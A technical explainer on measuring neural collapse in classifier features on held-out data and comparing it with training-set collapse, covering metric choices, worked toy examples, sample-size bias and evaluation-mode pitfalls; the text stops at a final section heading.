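# Measuring neural collapse on held-out data and comparing it with collapse on the training set

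## What neural collapse is and why it matters which data it is measured on

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears late in the training of neural-network classifiers. Once a network labels all of its training examples correctly, further training tends to pull the examples of each class towards a single point in the network's last hidden layer, and to spread the points for different classes evenly apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, after observing it in three network architectures across seven standard image datasets. They mainly studied the training examples, as has most later work. Neural collapse can also be measured on held-out data, meaning labelled examples from the same source that were not used in training (validation or test sets). The results on held-out data are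 often quite different.

### Features, class means and the two covariances

A classifier that sorts images into K classes passes each image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer is linear. It receives a vector $h$, called the image's feature vector or feature, and computes the score $\langle w_k, h\rangle + b_k$ for each class $k$, where $w_k$ is the weight vector for that class and $b_k$ is its bias. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Since a linear layer can only divide the space of features with flat boundaries, most of the separation between classes has to come from the earlier layers.

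The class mean $\mu_k$ is the average feature of the examples in class $k$, and the global mean $\mu_G$ is the average of the K class means. With $n$ examples in each class, two matrices describe how the features lie around these points:

$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\mu_G)(\mu_k-\mu_G)^\top$$

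The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ measures how far, and in which directions, examples deviate from their class mean. The between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ measures how far the class means are from the global mean.

A toy example with one-dimensional features shows why within-class variance has to be compared with between-class variance. Suppose two cat images have features 1 and 3, and two dog images have features 9 and 11. The class means are 2 and 10 and the global mean is 6, so the within-class variance is 1 and the between-class variance is 16. Multiplying every feature by ten raises the within-class variance to 100, but the cats are no harder to tell from the dogs, because the between-class variance also rises, to 1,600, and the ratio stays at 1 to 16.

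### The four properties

The first property, NC1, is that within-class spread vanishes: every feature converges to its class mean. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, add a correction to the original statement. The 2020 paper wrote the property as $\Sigma_W \to 0$ for simplicity, but the quantity it plotted was the within-class covariance relative to the between-class covariance. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the field, gives the usual metric as

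$$\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, a stand-in for the ordinary inverse. $\Sigma_B$ has no ordinary inverse here, since K means centred on their own average span at most K−1 dimensions and features usually have many more. In the toy case the metric comes to 1/32.

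Under NC2, the class means converge to equal lengths and equal pairwise angles when measured from the global mean, and the angles are as wide as K vectors allow. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, and its pairwise cosine is −1/(K−1). If the K centred means are scaled to length one and their common cosine is $c$, the squared length of their sum is $K + K(K-1)c$. This cannot be negative, so $c$ is at least −1/(K−1). The centred means sum to zero, so they reach this bound exactly.

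With K = 3 the cosine is −1/2, so the three means lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and their endpoints form an equilateral triangle. With K = 4 the endpoints form a regular tetrahedron. With K = 10 the angle between any two means is about 96 degrees, and for large K the means are nearly at right angles to each other.

Under NC3, the final layer's weights line up with this frame. Each $w_k$ approaches $\mu_k - \mu_G$ multiplied by a positive constant that is the same for every class.

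NC4 is a statement about decisions: the network comes to pick whichever class has its mean nearest to the feature. Much of this follows from the two properties before it. Writing $m_k$ for the centred mean $\mu_k - \mu_G$, the squared distance from any feature $h$ to a class mean is

$$\|h-\mu_k\|^2 = \|h-\mu_G\|^2 - 2\langle h-\mu_G,\, m_k\rangle + \|m_k\|^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, and under NC2 so is the last, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest inner product $\langle h-\mu_G, m_k\rangle$. Under NC3, that inner product is the network's score for class $k$ up to scale, provided the biases account for the global mean. This argument holds for every point $h$ in feature space, including points far from every class mean.

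### The phase after zero training error

Papyan and colleagues call the period in which these properties develop the terminal phase of training. It begins at the epoch (one pass through the training data) in which the training error first reaches zero. The loss can still fall after that, because error only counts wrong labels, while cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label. A network that gives the right label a probability of 0.6 makes no error on that image but still has a loss of about 0.51; at 0.99 the loss is about 0.01. Practitioners commonly continue training after the error reaches zero.

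It is less obvious why reducing the loss further should cause collapse, since many networks with the same decision boundaries and zero error have features that vary widely within each class. One explanation, which Kothapalli takes from work by Wojtowytsch and co-authors, is based on the convexity of cross-entropy. Because cross-entropy is a convex function of the network's outputs, the loss at the average of several outputs is never higher than the average of their losses. Replacing all the outputs in a class with their average therefore lowers the total loss or leaves it unchanged, so a sufficiently flexible network can collapse its outputs without increasing the loss. In practice the loss is a sum over the training examples, so this argument gives a reason to expect collapse only on those examples.

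Han and colleagues found the same four properties in networks trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, using three architectures and five datasets. They split the loss into terms, and the term tied to the frame shrank fastest. The class means moved into position early, and each class then compressed towards its mean during much of the remaining training. The within-class covariance never reached exactly zero in their experiments.

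Collapse is also less universal than the first reports suggested. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained about 3,900 networks and found that collapse depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. In one comparison on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, all the networks reached almost zero training error. Under stochastic gradient descent, the NC1 metric ended at 0.05 and NC3 at 0.35. Under AdamW, a popular method that shrinks the weights in a step separate from the gradient update, they ended at 0.20 and 0.78. AdamW still cut NC1 by 97% from its value at initialisation, so in that comparison the failure to collapse is clearer in the alignment of the weights (NC3) than in the spread of the features (NC1). Zhao and colleagues also note that in runs of realistic length all these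 metrics level off at small positive values, and that there is no rigorous threshold for counting a network as collapsed.

### The claim about generalisation

Papyan and colleagues argued that neural collapse has several benefits, among them "better generalization performance, better robustness, and better interpretability". Generalisation here means accuracy on inputs that the network has not seen. As evidence for better generalisation, they compared each network's test accuracy at the epoch when training error reached zero with its test accuracy at the end of training. Across 21 pairings of dataset and architecture, the median gain was about 0.35 percentage points, and accuracy fell in three pairings.

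That improvement is small but fairly consistent. It is harder to attribute it to collapse, because the comparison is between a network and an earlier state of the same network, and the training loss, the weights and the network's confidence in its predictions all changed along with the geometry. A direct test would suppress collapse while leaving the rest of training alone. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) describes an attempt at such a test, and reports that training and validation accuracy were unchanged when a penalty term kept collapse from forming. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) still introduces collapse as linked to generalisation, citing the 2020 paper.

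Papyan and colleagues originally measured the spread of features and the arrangement of class means on training images. They used test images only for NC4, checking how often the network's decision differed from the class with the nearest training mean. These two decision rules can agree on a test image and both be wrong, so their agreement doesn't show that the network classifies new examples correctly. By the argument above, the frame and the aligned weights are enough to produce the agreement, however far the test features lie from any class mean.

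### What the training measurement leaves open

If training in the cats and dogs example runs to full collapse, both training cats have the feature 2, both training dogs have the feature 10, and the within-class variance is zero. The network's boundary lies halfway between the two classes, at 6. Six new images might then have features of 1, 4 and 7 for the cats and 5, 8 and 11 for the dogs. Their class means are 4 and 8, their within-class variance is 6, and their between-class variance is 4. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance is therefore 1.5, compared with zero on the training examples. The network mislabels the cat at 7 and the dog at 5, but all six predictions still follow the nearest-class-centre rule.

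The definition of training collapse does not constrain how a model behaves on new data. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that one can construct a model that collapses perfectly on its training set and behaves as a random function on everything else. For example, a lookup table could return the correct class mean for each stored image and an arbitrary one for any other input. Similarly, a network trained on randomly assigned labels can only memorise them. Hui and colleagues also note that networks trained for less than one epoch do not fit their training set, and so show no training collapse, but can still match the accuracy of networks trained to zero error. They therefore class training collapse as a property of optimisation and define held-out collapse separately, with a strong form that requires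 new examples to gather at the correct class centre and a weak form that accepts any of the K centres.

Much of the mathematical theory has the same gap. The most common approach, the unconstrained features model, drops the earlier layers and lets the optimiser choose each training example's feature freely. This makes the four properties provable, but it also removes the inputs from the problem, so no function remains that could assign a feature to a new image. Wu and Mondelli (2025) object to the model in *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* because a theory that ignores the data distribution cannot relate training collapse to test error.

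In a 2022 AIhub interview, *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks*, the original researchers reported seeing collapse on test data too, "but at a much slower rate", and listed its implications for generalisation as future work. Hui and colleagues, who followed the measurement procedure of the 2020 paper, concluded that collapse does not occur on test data. Part of this disagreement may be over the definition of collapse. Hui and colleagues use the word only for a spread that goes to zero as training continues on a training set of fixed size, so a spread that falls slowly and then levels off would not qualify.

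## Choosing the statistic and the class centres

Researchers measure collapse on held-out data by comparing how far examples lie from their class centre with how far apart the classes are. They use several formulas and differ on where to place the class centre. The same network on the same images can score 0 under one combination of formula and centre and above 0.5 under another.

### A worked example

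Suppose a network has two equally common classes, A and B, and one-dimensional features. Training has run to full collapse, so every training example of A has the feature +1 and every training example of B has −1. On held-out data, the network puts 90% of each class at that class's training point and 10% at the other class's point. The figures for this example and its later variations are calculated from invented features, not measured on a real network.

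On the training data the within-class variance is 0, and so is any ratio with that variance in the numerator. The held-out mean of A is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and the held-out mean of B is −0.8. The square of every feature is 1, so the held-out variance within each class is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Both means are 0.8 from the global mean of 0, so the between-class variance is 0.8² = 0.64.

### Dividing within-class by between-class variance

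The simplest statistic is the variance ratio,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)}$$

The trace of a covariance matrix is the sum of the variances along each coordinate. The numerator is therefore the average squared distance of a feature from its class centre, and the denominator is the average squared distance of a class centre from the global mean. In the example, the ratio is 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625. Hui and colleagues use this ratio for both training and held-out data, and Sakamoto and Sato (2025) define NC1 as this ratio in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*.

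The metric in Kothapalli, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})/K$, looks similar but behaves differently when features have more than one coordinate. The trace is a sum over the directions in which the class means differ, where each term is the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance along that direction. Because of the pseudo-inverse, within-class variance in any other direction does not contribute. With a single coordinate there is only one direction, so the metric is the variance ratio divided by the number of classes, which is 0.28 here.

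Suppose the held-out features also have a second coordinate that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of the class and the first coordinate, and the classifier puts no weight on it. This adds 1 to the within-class variance and nothing to the between-class variance, so the variance ratio rises to 1.36/0.64 = 2.125, nearly four times its old value. The pseudo-inverse metric stays at 0.28 and the accuracy stays at 90%.

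Whether the second coordinate should count depends on the purpose of the measurement. Collapse means that features gather at a point, and these features are now more spread out, which is a reason to prefer the variance ratio. If the aim is to know whether a classifier can tell the classes apart, the extra spread is harmless and the pseudo-inverse metric is the better guide.

The pseudo-inverse divides by the between-class variance even in directions where that variance is tiny, so a single pair of classes whose held-out means nearly coincide can dominate the result. For example, a network might collapse three classes, A, B and C, in training to the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the centre, and get 13.3% of held-out examples wrong. The errors could be spread evenly over all the classes, or the network could send 20% of A to B's corner and 20% of B to A's, and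 make no mistakes involving C.

The variance ratio falls from 0.56 for the even errors to 0.47 for the concentrated ones, while the pseudo-inverse metric rises from 0.375 to 0.59. When the errors are concentrated, class C stays far from the other two, which keeps the average between-class variance high and the variance ratio low. But along the line that joins A and B, the within-class variance is 0.32 and the between-class variance is only 0.18, which raises the pseudo-inverse metric. Two statistics that are both called NC1 can therefore rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

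Papers don't always make clear which statistic they mean. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, cite the 2020 paper by Papyan and colleagues for the pseudo-inverse metric, while Hui and colleagues present the variance ratio as exactly that paper's procedure. Saying that a study follows the original measurement is therefore not enough to identify the formula.

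### Comparing classes two at a time

Li and colleagues also point out that the pseudo-inverse is expensive to compute for large models. One of the cheaper alternatives they mention is the class-distance normalised variance, or CDNV, which Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, introduced. For classes $i$ and $j$ it is

$$V_{ij}=\frac{v_i+v_j}{2\,\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}$$

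where $v_i$ is the average squared distance of the class-$i$ features from their mean. Averaging over all pairs of classes gives one number for the network. Galanti and colleagues regard the definition as essentially the same as the original one and chose it because it makes the theory simpler.

In the two-class example the CDNV is 0.36/1.6² = 0.14, a quarter of the variance ratio of 0.56. This factor of four holds for any two classes, because the squared distance between the means is four times the between-class variance. The CDNV can therefore look like much stronger collapse than the variance ratio, although both are computed from the same features.

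The CDNV computes a ratio for each pair of classes and then averages the ratios, so a pair that lies close together counts for more than it does in the variance ratio. In the three-class comparison, the average CDNV rises from 0.19 for even errors to 0.21 for concentrated ones. Wu and Papyan wanted a stronger effect of this kind in *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of language models. The classes there are tokens, which differ greatly in frequency and in how easily a model confuses them. Their variant divides by a further squared distance between the means, which puts more weight on the noisiest pairs. In the three-class comparison it rises from 0.10 to 0.16. However, the variant depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by ten divides the value by 100, so it can only compare networks whose features are on a common scale.

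Like the variance ratio, the CDNV counts spread in every direction. The irrelevant second coordinate raises it from 0.14 to 0.53. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, work with a version that avoids this, which they credit to an earlier paper by Luthra and co-authors. Let $u_{ij}$ be the vector of length one that points from the mean of class $i$ to the mean of class $j$. The directional CDNV is

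$$\tilde V_{ij}=\frac{u_{ij}^\top\,\Sigma_i\,u_{ij}}{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}$$

where $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance of class $i$ alone. The numerator is the variance of class $i$ along the line through the two means. Only this part of the spread can change which of the two means is nearer, since moving a feature at right angles to the line changes its squared distance to both means by the same amount. In the example the directional CDNV is 0.14 with or without the second coordinate.

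The two measures can differ greatly on real images. Luthra and colleagues trained networks for 1,000 epochs on mini-ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection, with four self-supervised methods, which learn features from images without labels. They tracked both measures on the training and test sets. The directional CDNV fell from a range of 0.5 to 2 to a range of about 0.03 to 0.125. The ordinary CDNV fell only modestly, and in some runs it rose for a while, so someone who looked only at that measure would have concluded that little had changed.

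Self-supervised training does not directly reduce the total spread within a class, so the contrast may be smaller in ordinary classifiers. But a classifier's held-out features can still vary in directions that its last layer does not use, and comparing the two versions is an easy way to check whether they do.

Published values of the ordinary CDNV also differ in scale because Luthra and colleagues leave out the 2 in the denominator, which makes their values twice as large as those from the original formula.

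### Dividing by the largest feature

Sakamoto and Sato object to the variance ratio for another reason. If a network maps every image to nearly the same point, the features have certainly contracted, but the ratio need not be small, because the between-class variance has shrunk along with the within-class variance. They prefer to divide by the square of $B_g$, the length of the longest feature vector that the network can produce for any input:

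$$\mathrm{RNC1}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{B_g^2}$$

In the two-class example, the longest feature has length 1 and the held-out RNC1 is 0.36. Including the second coordinate increases the longest feature's length to √2 and RNC1 to 1.36/2 = 0.68.

RNC1 does not measure how far apart the classes are. It can approach zero in a network that has not separated them at all, so it should be reported with a separate measure of the class means. It also depends on where the features lie relative to the origin. Adding 10 to every feature in the one-coordinate example preserves the distances between features, and therefore every other statistic here, but it increases the length of the longest feature to 11 and reduces RNC1 from 0.36 to 0.003. In practice, $B_g$ must be estimated from the longest feature in a sample, and a single outlier can inflate that estimate. The training and held-out values should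 use the same $B_g$, because otherwise part of the gap between them will come from the difference in divisors.

The table gives the held-out value of each statistic for the two-class example, measured from the held-out means.

| Statistic | One coordinate | With the irrelevant coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio | 0.56 | 2.13 |
| Pseudo-inverse metric | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| CDNV | 0.14 | 0.53 |
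| Directional CDNV | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| RNC1 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Nearest-class-centre accuracy | 90% | 90% |

### Nearest-centre accuracy and the arrangement of the means

Nearest-class-centre accuracy is the share of held-out examples that lie closer to their own class's centre than to any other class's centre. It depends only on which centre is nearest, not on how far away it is. Suppose half of the held-out A examples had the feature 0.1 and half 1.9, with B as the mirror image. The accuracy would be 100%, but the within-class variance and the variance ratio would both be 0.81. That is a larger spread than in the original example, where one example in ten is wrong.

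This accuracy is easy to confuse with NC4, the rate at which the network's decision matches the class with the nearest training mean. Zhao and colleagues found that NC4 held whenever training accuracy was close to 100%, whether or not the other three properties had developed, so they left it out of their main analysis as redundant.

The measures of NC2 describe the arrangement of the class means. Zhao and colleagues use one for equal lengths and one for equal angles. With $m_k=\mu_k-\mu_G$ as before, they are

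$$\frac{\mathrm{std}_k\,\|m_k\|}{\mathrm{avg}_k\,\|m_k\|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{avg}_{k\neq k'}\left|\cos(m_k,m_{k'})+\frac{1}{K-1}\right|$$

Both measures are zero for a perfect simplex frame. One can compute them from held-out means as well as training means, but they are a weak indicator of how many errors the network makes. With two classes, the centred means are always equal and opposite, so both measures are zero regardless of the features. With more classes, errors spread evenly over the wrong classes pull every held-out mean the same distance towards the middle, which shrinks the frame without changing its shape.

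Concentrated errors do change the shape. In the three-class example where the network confuses only A with B, the held-out means of A and B have length 0.72 while that of C keeps length 1, and the angle between A and B narrows from 120 to 92 degrees. The length measure becomes 0.16 and the angle measure 0.28. On held-out means, these measures therefore depend on which classes the network confuses, but not on the spread around each mean.

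Sakamoto and Sato measure NC2 with a condition number, the largest singular value of the matrix of class means divided by the smallest. They do not subtract the global mean first, so the value reaches its minimum of 1 when the class means are orthogonal and equal in length. Such means form a simplex frame once centred. But a simplex frame that is already centred on the origin has linearly dependent means, so its condition number is infinite. A high condition number can therefore result from the position of the origin rather than the arrangement of the classes.

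The metrics also have different scales. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the smallest values of NC2 and NC3 were around 0.1, while NC1 could go ten times lower. They have no common threshold, so they compare each metric with its value in the untrained network and with the smallest value in any of their runs. The untrained network can also be used to check a held-out measurement, because it has not seen any data and so its training and held-out values should agree apart from sampling noise.

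### Where to measure the spread from

All the held-out values so far use the mean of the held-out examples as the class centre. Hui and colleagues measure strong held-out collapse the same way, so their strong ratio in the two-class example is the 0.5625 found above.

To measure weak collapse, they discard the labels and run k-means clustering on the held-out features. K-means looks for the K centres that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre, and they use these centres in place of the class means. (Their printed formula has "arg min" in the numerator, which would return a cluster's index, but they evidently mean the smallest squared distance.) In the example, k-means finds the points +1 and −1, and every held-out feature sits exactly on one of them, so the weak ratio is 0. It would still be 0 if the network mapped each held-out input to one of the two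 points at random.

Hui and colleagues report a smaller weak variance than strong variance for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The definitions make this almost inevitable, because the class means are one possible set of K centres, and the best set k-means could find has a total squared distance no larger than theirs. The size of the difference is more informative than its sign, since a large difference suggests that many held-out examples gather around a centre other than their own.

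The weak ratio can be low even when the clusters are unrelated to the classes. If the irrelevant coordinate in the example took the values +3 and −3 instead of +1 and −1, k-means would split the features along that coordinate. The variance would be 1 within each cluster and 9 between clusters, giving a weak ratio of 0.11, while the strong ratio on the same features would be 14.6. One remedy is to use each example's distance to the nearest training class mean, which ties the centres to the classes but still allows an example to be matched to the wrong class.

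Training means are also the natural centres for asking whether new examples go to the points where the training examples went. For any set of $n$ features $h_i$ with mean $\bar h$, and any fixed point $c$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|h_i-c\|^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|h_i-\bar h\|^2+\|\bar h-c\|^2$$

This follows from writing $h_i-c$ as $(h_i-\bar h)+(\bar h-c)$ and expanding the square. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. With $c$ as the training mean, the average squared distance from it equals the held-out variance plus the squared shift between the two means. In the example, the 10% of misplaced examples each lie 2 away from their training mean, so the average squared distance is 0.1 × 2² = 0.40. Of this, 0.36 is the held-out variance and 0.04 is the squared shift of the mean from 1 to 0.8.

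We must also choose the denominator. Dividing 0.40 by the between-class variance of the training means, which is 1, gives 0.40, while dividing by the held-out value of 0.64 gives 0.625. The first result is below the strong ratio of 0.5625 and the second is above it, even though the spread about the training means is never smaller than the spread about the held-out means. If a paper reports only "the ratio about training means" without specifying the denominator, readers can't reconstruct the number.

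Reporting the variance and the shift separately is more informative than reporting either total. If the training means were +1 for A and −1 for B, and every held-out A example had the feature 0.5 and every B example −0.5, the held-out variance and the strong ratio would both be 0. The examples would have collapsed, but not to the training centres, so the whole spread about the training means, 0.25, would come from the shift. If the network instead sent every held-out A example to −1 and every B example to +1, it would get every example wrong. The strong ratio would still be 0, and only the squared shift, which would be 4, would reveal this. Nearest-class-centre accuracy would also miss the failure if the centres were the held-out means, because it would be 100%, whereas it would be 0% with the training means.

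The same identity affects the curves that Hui and colleagues plot over the course of training. They compute the class centres once, from the network at the final training step, and measure the features at every earlier step against them. An early point on such a curve therefore includes the distance between the class mean at that step and its final position, as well as the spread around the current mean. The denominator also comes from the final step. Only the last point is an ordinary variance ratio, and a curve could fall partly because the class means are moving toward their final positions. Measuring the spread alone requires recomputing the centres at each step.

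### How much spread errors alone produce

The strong ratio of 0.5625 in the example comes entirely from misclassified examples, since every feature coincides with one of the two training points. A similar calculation for K classes gives the ratio to expect from a given error rate.

Let the training means form a simplex frame around the global mean, each at distance 1. A held-out example lands on its own class's point with probability $1-e$ and on each of the other $K-1$ points with probability $e/(K-1)$. The K centred means add up to zero, so the other $K-1$ of them add up to $-m_k$, and the held-out mean of class $k$ is

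$$(1-e)\,m_k-\frac{e}{K-1}\,m_k=a\,m_k,\qquad a=1-\frac{eK}{K-1}$$

Every feature has length 1, so the within-class variance is $1-a^2$ and the between-class variance is $a^2$. The strong ratio is $(1-a^2)/a^2$. For ten classes and 10% errors, $a$ is 0.889 and the ratio is about 0.27.

| Held-out error | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
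| 10% | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 1.78 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Two classes give larger values because the wrong class's point is directly opposite the correct one. With ten classes the points are nearly at right angles, so a misplaced example lies closer to the correct one. Measuring from the training means instead, and dividing by their between-class variance, gives exactly $2eK/(K-1)$, or 0.22 for ten classes and a 10% error rate.

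These figures help interpret a measured ratio. Suppose a ten-class network with 90% held-out accuracy has a strong ratio of 0.9. Complete collapse onto the training centres, with evenly spread errors, would give 0.27, so the held-out features must be scattered in some further way. If the ratio were about 0.3, the errors alone could account for most of the spread.

A real network's ratio can also fall below its reference value, because a misclassified example need not lie at the wrong class's centre. In the earlier example with cats and dogs, two of the six new images were misclassified. The reference value for two classes with an error of one third is 8, but the actual ratio was 1.5 because both images lay just across the boundary. Concentrated errors also lower the ratio. In the three-class example above, the reference value is 0.56, but confusing only A with B lowered the ratio to 0.47.

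For two classes that are mirror images of each other, a result in Luthra and colleagues gives the true minimum. They apply Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity with a given variance can lie far to one side of its mean. If a nearest-centre rule uses the exact class means, its error in telling class $i$ from class $j$ is at most

$$\frac{4\tilde V_{ij}}{1+4\tilde V_{ij}}$$

With a single coordinate, $4\tilde V_{ij}$ is the variance ratio. Rearranging the inequality shows that an error rate of $e$ requires a ratio of at least $e/(1-e)$, and further coordinates can only increase the ratio. For a 10% error rate the minimum is 0.11, about a fifth of the reference value of 0.5625. A network reaches this minimum when a tenth of each class lies exactly on the boundary and the rest of the class lies at a single point. The upper bound that the inequality gives on the error is loose,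 since a ratio of 0.5625 guarantees only that the error is at most 36%, and in the example it is 10%.

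## Sample size and other conditions that must match

The two-class example assumes that we know each class's mean and variance. In practice we estimate them from n examples per class, and with few examples the classes look tighter and further apart than they are. Held-out sets are usually smaller than training sets, so this bias usually affects the held-out ratio more. Differences in how the network runs on the two sets, or in which examples they contain, can also create or hide a gap between the two ratios.

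### How small samples lower the ratio

Let $v$ be the true variance within each class and $b$ the true between-class variance. The mean of $n$ independent examples from a class has an expected squared distance of $v/n$ from the true class mean. By the identity in the previous section, the examples' average squared distance from the true mean equals their variance around the sample mean plus the squared distance between the sample mean and the true mean. The average squared distance from the true mean has expected value $v$, so the measured variance has expected value $v - v/n = v(1-1/n)$.

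The same errors push the class means apart. Each measured mean is the true mean plus a random error, which adds $v/n$ to its average squared distance from a fixed point. The global mean moves with these errors, which takes back a share of $1/K$. The measured ratio is therefore about

$$\frac{v\,(1-1/n)}{b+\frac{v}{n}\,(1-1/K)}$$

In the two-class example, $v$ is 0.36 and $b$ is 0.64. With ten examples per class, the within-class variance falls to 0.324 and the between-class variance rises to 0.658, so the ratio drops from 0.5625 to about 0.49. With a thousand examples per class, the ratio is 0.562.

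For a true ratio $r$, the relative shortfall is roughly $(1+r(1-1/K))/n$. Hui and colleagues used 1,500 test images per class from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the shortfall is about 0.1% for a true ratio of 1. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 100 test images each, which gives a shortfall of about 2% for the same ratio. The bias lowers the measured ratio, so it can't explain a held-out ratio that is larger than the training ratio. Kothapalli observes test CDNV values about ten times the training values, and a smaller test set would tend to shrink that gap.

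### When the classes are not separated at all

Suppose all K classes have the same feature distribution, for instance because someone assigned the labels at random. Then $b$ is zero, and the true ratio is infinite. The measured ratio is finite, because random errors in the class means still leave some distance between them. Setting $b=0$ in the formula gives

$$\frac{(n-1)K}{K-1}$$

For ten classes, the ratio without class structure is 1,110 with 1,000 examples per class, but only 110 with 100 per class. A held-out ratio of 110 can therefore mean weak separation in a large sample or no separation in a small one. Dividing the ratio without class structure by the measured ratio gives the F statistic from analysis of variance, which is close to 1 when the classes do not differ. Without class structure, the CDNV is $(n-1)/2$. The pseudo-inverse metric has no equally simple value because it depends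 on how the spread is divided among directions.

For the same reason, an untrained network is a fair check only when the sample sizes are equal. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class, so a network with no class structure would score about 5,550 on the training set and 1,110 on the test set. Real untrained networks separate the classes slightly, which narrows the difference. For example, if the true ratio were 100, the measurements would average about 98 on the training set and 92 on the test set.

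### Correcting for sample size

The simplest fix is to draw the same number of examples per class from both sets, repeat the draw several times, and average the results. Both values will still be slightly too low, but the comparison will no longer depend on the size of the test set.

One can also correct the bias directly. Multiplying the measured within-class variance by $n/(n-1)$ gives an estimate of $v$, and subtracting $(v/n)(1-1/K)$ from the measured between-class variance gives an estimate of $b$. In the example with ten per class, these corrections turn 0.324 and 0.658 back into 0.36 and 0.64. If the corrected between-class variance is near zero or negative, the sample is too small to show any separation, and the ratio is not useful.

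A bootstrap interval shows how much the held-out ratio depends on the particular sample. One draws n examples with replacement from each class, recomputes the means and the ratio, and repeats this about a thousand times. The usual interval is the range of the middle 95% of the results, but resampling adds a similar bias a second time. In the ten-per-class example, the resampled ratios would centre on about 0.43, while the measured ratio is 0.49 and the true ratio is 0.5625. Reflecting the interval around the measured value removes most of this error, since 0.49 + (0.49 − 0.43) = 0.55. The interval does not include variation between training runs, and measuring that variation requires training several networks.

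Other measurements of features also depend on sample size. Li and colleagues suggest measuring how many dimensions each class's features span by their rank, which cannot exceed the number of examples. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced a network that predicts how a simulated two-room world will change. In the training logs, one version's features appeared about five percentage points worse than another's for reading off the agent's position. When both networks were tested on the same 4,000 held-out frames, after a repair to their normalisation layers, the difference was 0.06 points. Singh explains that the position readout used in the test during training was fitted to far fewer samples.

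### Running the network the same way on both sets

Dropout sets a random subset of units to zero during training. As *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) explains, practitioners normally turn it off for evaluation, and if it stays on, every pass draws a new random subset. The same image then has a different feature on each pass. Suppose the two-class network applies dropout to its feature at a rate of one half and doubles the surviving values to keep the average unchanged. If dropout is on when the training features are measured, a collapsed feature of 1 becomes 0 or 2, so the training variance and ratio are both 1. The held-out ratio, measured with dropout off, is still 0.5625, so the held-out data appear more collapsed than the training data.

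During training, batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations using the mean and variance of the current batch, so an image's feature depends on the other images in the batch. If a batch contains only one class, the layer subtracts that class's mean and can erase the difference between classes. In evaluation mode, the layer uses running averages from training, so the feature depends only on the image.

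Both sets should therefore go through the network in evaluation mode, though this is not always enough. In Singh's experiments, a batch-normalisation layer inflated the validation loss by up to 300 times while the training loss was flat or falling. This happened when the layer's running variance was far below the actual scale of the activations and the weights were still changing. The experiments used one random seed and no classifier, but many classifiers have the same kind of layer. One can check for the problem quickly by measuring the training images in both training and evaluation mode. If the results differ greatly, one can freeze the weights and recompute the running averages on training images.

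Preprocessing must match too. Singh ran the original network's released weights on images with and without the standard ImageNet pixel normalisation. With normalisation, the prediction error was 0.41 times that of a baseline that assumes nothing moves. Without it, the error was 5.1 times the baseline's.

Random augmentation, such as cropping and flipping, is a common cause of mismatched preprocessing because training code often applies it only to training images. *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that strong augmentation adds variation within each class, and that Papyan and colleagues trained without it. Collapse can still be measured fairly in a network trained with augmentation if the measurement uses plain images from both sets or applies the same random transformations to both.

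The features must also come from the same layer. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) plots each layer's CDNV on training and test data, and collapse generally increases with depth. In a small network that Hui and colleagues trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, the last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first layer collapsed least.

Both measurements must also use the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. The weights change during a training epoch, so features saved during the epoch should not replace a separate pass over the training images afterwards. If researchers choose the checkpoint by its validation accuracy, the test set is the better source of held-out features, because the validation set has influenced the choice. Zhu and colleagues add that stopping early based on validation accuracy can end training before collapse develops.

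### Matching the examples

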